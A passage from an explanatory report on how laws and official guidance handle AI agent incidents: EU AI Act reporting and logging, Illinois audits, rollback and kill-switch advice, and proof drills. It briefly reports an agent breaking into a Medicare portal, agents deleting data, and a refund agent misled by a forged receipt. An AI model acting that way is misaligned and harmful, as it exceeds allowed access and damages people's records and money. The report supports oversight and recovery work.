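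The EU deadlines are upper limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident. That standard suits AI services, where investigations often find only a probable cause. The first report may be incomplete, so a provider can't easily justify silence by saying its investigation is unfinished, as OpenAI did after its agent broke into the Medicare portal.

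**All these deadlines run from the discovery of an incident, so they do not shorten the time it takes to detect one.** In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but told Services Australia only on 10 September. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August at the latest, and a 15-day rule by 27 August, so either would have saved at least two weeks. Neither would have shortened the delay of up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. The reports also go to a regulator, which then has to warn those affected.

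Under a reporting deadline of this kind, a company could even benefit from monitoring less, because it would have fewer incidents to report. The EU's duty to monitor actively after release is meant to prevent this, but its success depends on monitoring methods that are still immature.

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it must take over the provider's reporting duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, on the Commission's consultation about incident reporting, explains that a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The shop would therefore need a contact at the software company who responds at weekends. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, only violations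 of fundamental rights fall under Article 73 in sectors with their own equivalent reporting rules.

During its investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the Act also requires immediate corrective action. If the software company finds that a false entry in the agent's memory is causing the rejections, deletes it and rolls back to an older model, it stops the harm but may destroy the evidence. The safest course is to stop the agent, copy its model, memory, settings and logs, inform the authorities, and only then repair it. A company can do this quickly only if it has already worked out how to save all those parts together.

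It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems already apply. The Omnibus did not postpone them, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply.

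### Independent audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

A yearly audit is reasonable for checking an organisation's procedures, such as whether it keeps logs, follows its published safety framework and reports incidents. It is much less informative about a model's behaviour, because a developer may release several models between audits and the failure rate measured for one doesn't apply to the next. If the auditor examined how the developer detects changes in behaviour, the findings would stay useful for longer than a single set of test results.

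In the EU, the Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, appoint independent auditors and order a company to retain data. A retention order can stop the automatic deletion of logs and backups during an investigation, but it can't recover what the company has already deleted.

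### What official guidance recommends

The guidance on agents from May 2026 by ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies is advice, addressed to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies. It deals with recovery much more directly than the laws do:

- **Rollback.** Developers should keep versions of an agent so that they can return it to "known-good agent behaviours" when it becomes unpredictable.
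- **Fail-safe defaults.** An agent that is uncertain should stop and pass the matter to a person. If some functions fail, the rest should keep working.
- **Graduated autonomy.** Operators should start an agent with limited access and extend it step by step. They should use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend the agent's powers and when to take them away again.
- **Tested response plans.** Organisations should develop procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and test them.
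- **Reversibility.** Organisations should classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and the agent should have no say in it.

The agencies also say that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should review any request to delete logs. Most of this guidance agrees with what the incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest. However, the recommendations are brief and contain no thresholds, so an operator who wants a "known-good" version still has to decide how many test runs are enough. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which may rule out an agent that moves money for 10,000 customers a day.

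Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has extended the technical standard for AI in the Australian government to cover agents. It describes the additions as best-practice guidance for government agencies. It recommends kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, so that an agency can quickly halt an agent, contain the harm and "restore the last known safe state". It also asks agencies to define what an agent may remember, where each memory came from, how long it lasts and how to delete it. These memory controls help with rollback, because restoring an old model without cleaning its memory may not return the agent to a safe state.

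The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific statement and explicitly not a policy document. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, including employees of leading AI developers and government institutes. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including auditability (whether others can check what an agent did) and interruptibility (whether people can stop it). The list also includes least privilege, runtime assurance and human oversight, but no principle is named for recovery or reversal. The main report gives more weight to incident response than the 2025 edition did. It makes "societal resilience" a separate research area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

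### Which duties require proof?

Some of these duties require only a document, while others require a working mechanism. Very few require a company to demonstrate a recovery.

| Duty or recommendation | Status | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | EU law | A working function, but no test that anyone can reconstruct a case |
| Six months of logs | EU law | The logs themselves |
| Override and stop | EU law | A working function |
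| Backup or fail-safe plan | Optional in EU law | Nothing that a provider must demonstrate |
| Monitoring after release | EU law | A plan, and data collected under it |
| Safety framework | California and New York law | A published document |
| Annual audit | Illinois law | An outsider's examination |
| Tested response plan | Advice from six agencies | A rehearsal of detection, containment and recovery |

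Of the EU duties in the table, the duty to provide a stop function comes closest to a recovery test, because a provider must show that its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. None of these duties requires anyone to restore a backup, return to an earlier model or reverse a sample of actions. The only entry that calls for a rehearsed recovery is non-binding advice.

Companies may have only a written policy even where the law requires a working process. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says most mid-sized companies have a policy on how long to keep records. But they often lack proof that the policy covers the AI system in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs. Incident response has a similar gap, because a general plan for cyberattacks doesn't tell employees what to do when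 a screening agent starts producing strange rejections.

### Proof drills

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a simple way to expose such gaps. A supervisor picks one recent case and asks the company to reconstruct it from its records before a deadline. For the refund agent, a drill could work like this:

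1. **Choose.** The supervisor asks about the £900 refund on order 5120.
2. **Collect.** The shop has a limited time to assemble a file. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some services, with the time depending on the risk.
3. **Check.** An independent reviewer tries to follow the case from beginning to end, using only the file.
4. **Repair and repeat.** If something is missing, the shop names a person to fix the gap and then takes the test again.

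The file needs four kinds of record. The first is a timestamped account of the customer's message, the agent's output, the action taken and any change an employee made. The second identifies the system in use at the time, including the model, instructions, important settings and approvals for changes. The third shows what information the decision relied on and where it came from, which here would include the forged receipt. The fourth lists the person responsible, the checks that took place and what the shop changed afterwards.

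Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of weak controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. A drill takes a supervisor little work because it doesn't require auditing the whole system. It can also reveal that a firm has an ethics statement and an organisation chart but no record of which model was running in a given month.

A single case is weak evidence, however. If the shop could reconstruct only 80% of its cases, it would still pass a drill on one randomly chosen case 80% of the time, but it would pass on all of five such cases only 33% of the time. The supervisor also has to choose the cases, since the shop would pick tidy ones. Bouzoukas reports no trials of the idea, so its usefulness in practice is unknown.

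A proof drill tests only the records, not whether the shop can recover from a mistake. The shop could fully explain the £900 refund and still have no way to get the money back. A supervisor could test recovery the same way, by naming a date and asking the shop to restore an isolated copy of the agent as it was that day, run its test cases, and list the refunds it would need to correct. That would take more work than assembling a file, so it makes sense mainly for services that can do serious harm.

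### Are the rules too burdensome or too weak?

The European Union says it postponed its rules because of the burden on companies. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were both late. According to the Omnibus, these delays made compliance more expensive than expected, and costs would have risen further if the duties had started in August 2026. The Omnibus also lets more small companies use a simplified quality management system. Concern about the burden is reasonable, because a fixed amount of paperwork costs a small company proportionally much more than a large one.

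That argument is mainly about timing and paperwork, though. The Omnibus kept the duties to log, oversee and correct high-risk systems, and Bindschaedler and colleagues found that the technical part of logging takes few resources. A drawback of the delay is that systems that reach the market before December 2027 can stay exempt as long as their design doesn't change significantly.

Other critics argue that even full compliance would miss many failures. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* contends that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to satisfy the Act when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that existed only on paper. For example, if a recruiter approves an AI agent's 300 rejections in ten minutes, a log of the agent's outputs will look normal. An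 investigator also needs to know what the recruiter saw and how long they spent on each application.

Bengio and colleagues argue more broadly that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The deletions of 2025 and 2026 support this, since separate backups and narrower permissions were available long before AI agents existed.

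Both criticisms can be true of the same rule. A small provider might spend weeks writing a monitoring plan that satisfies the Act and never find out that its backups can't be restored. Replacing some of the required documents with an occasional drill could reduce paperwork and better show whether the company can recover. The Omnibus simplified some documents but did not add a requirement for drills.
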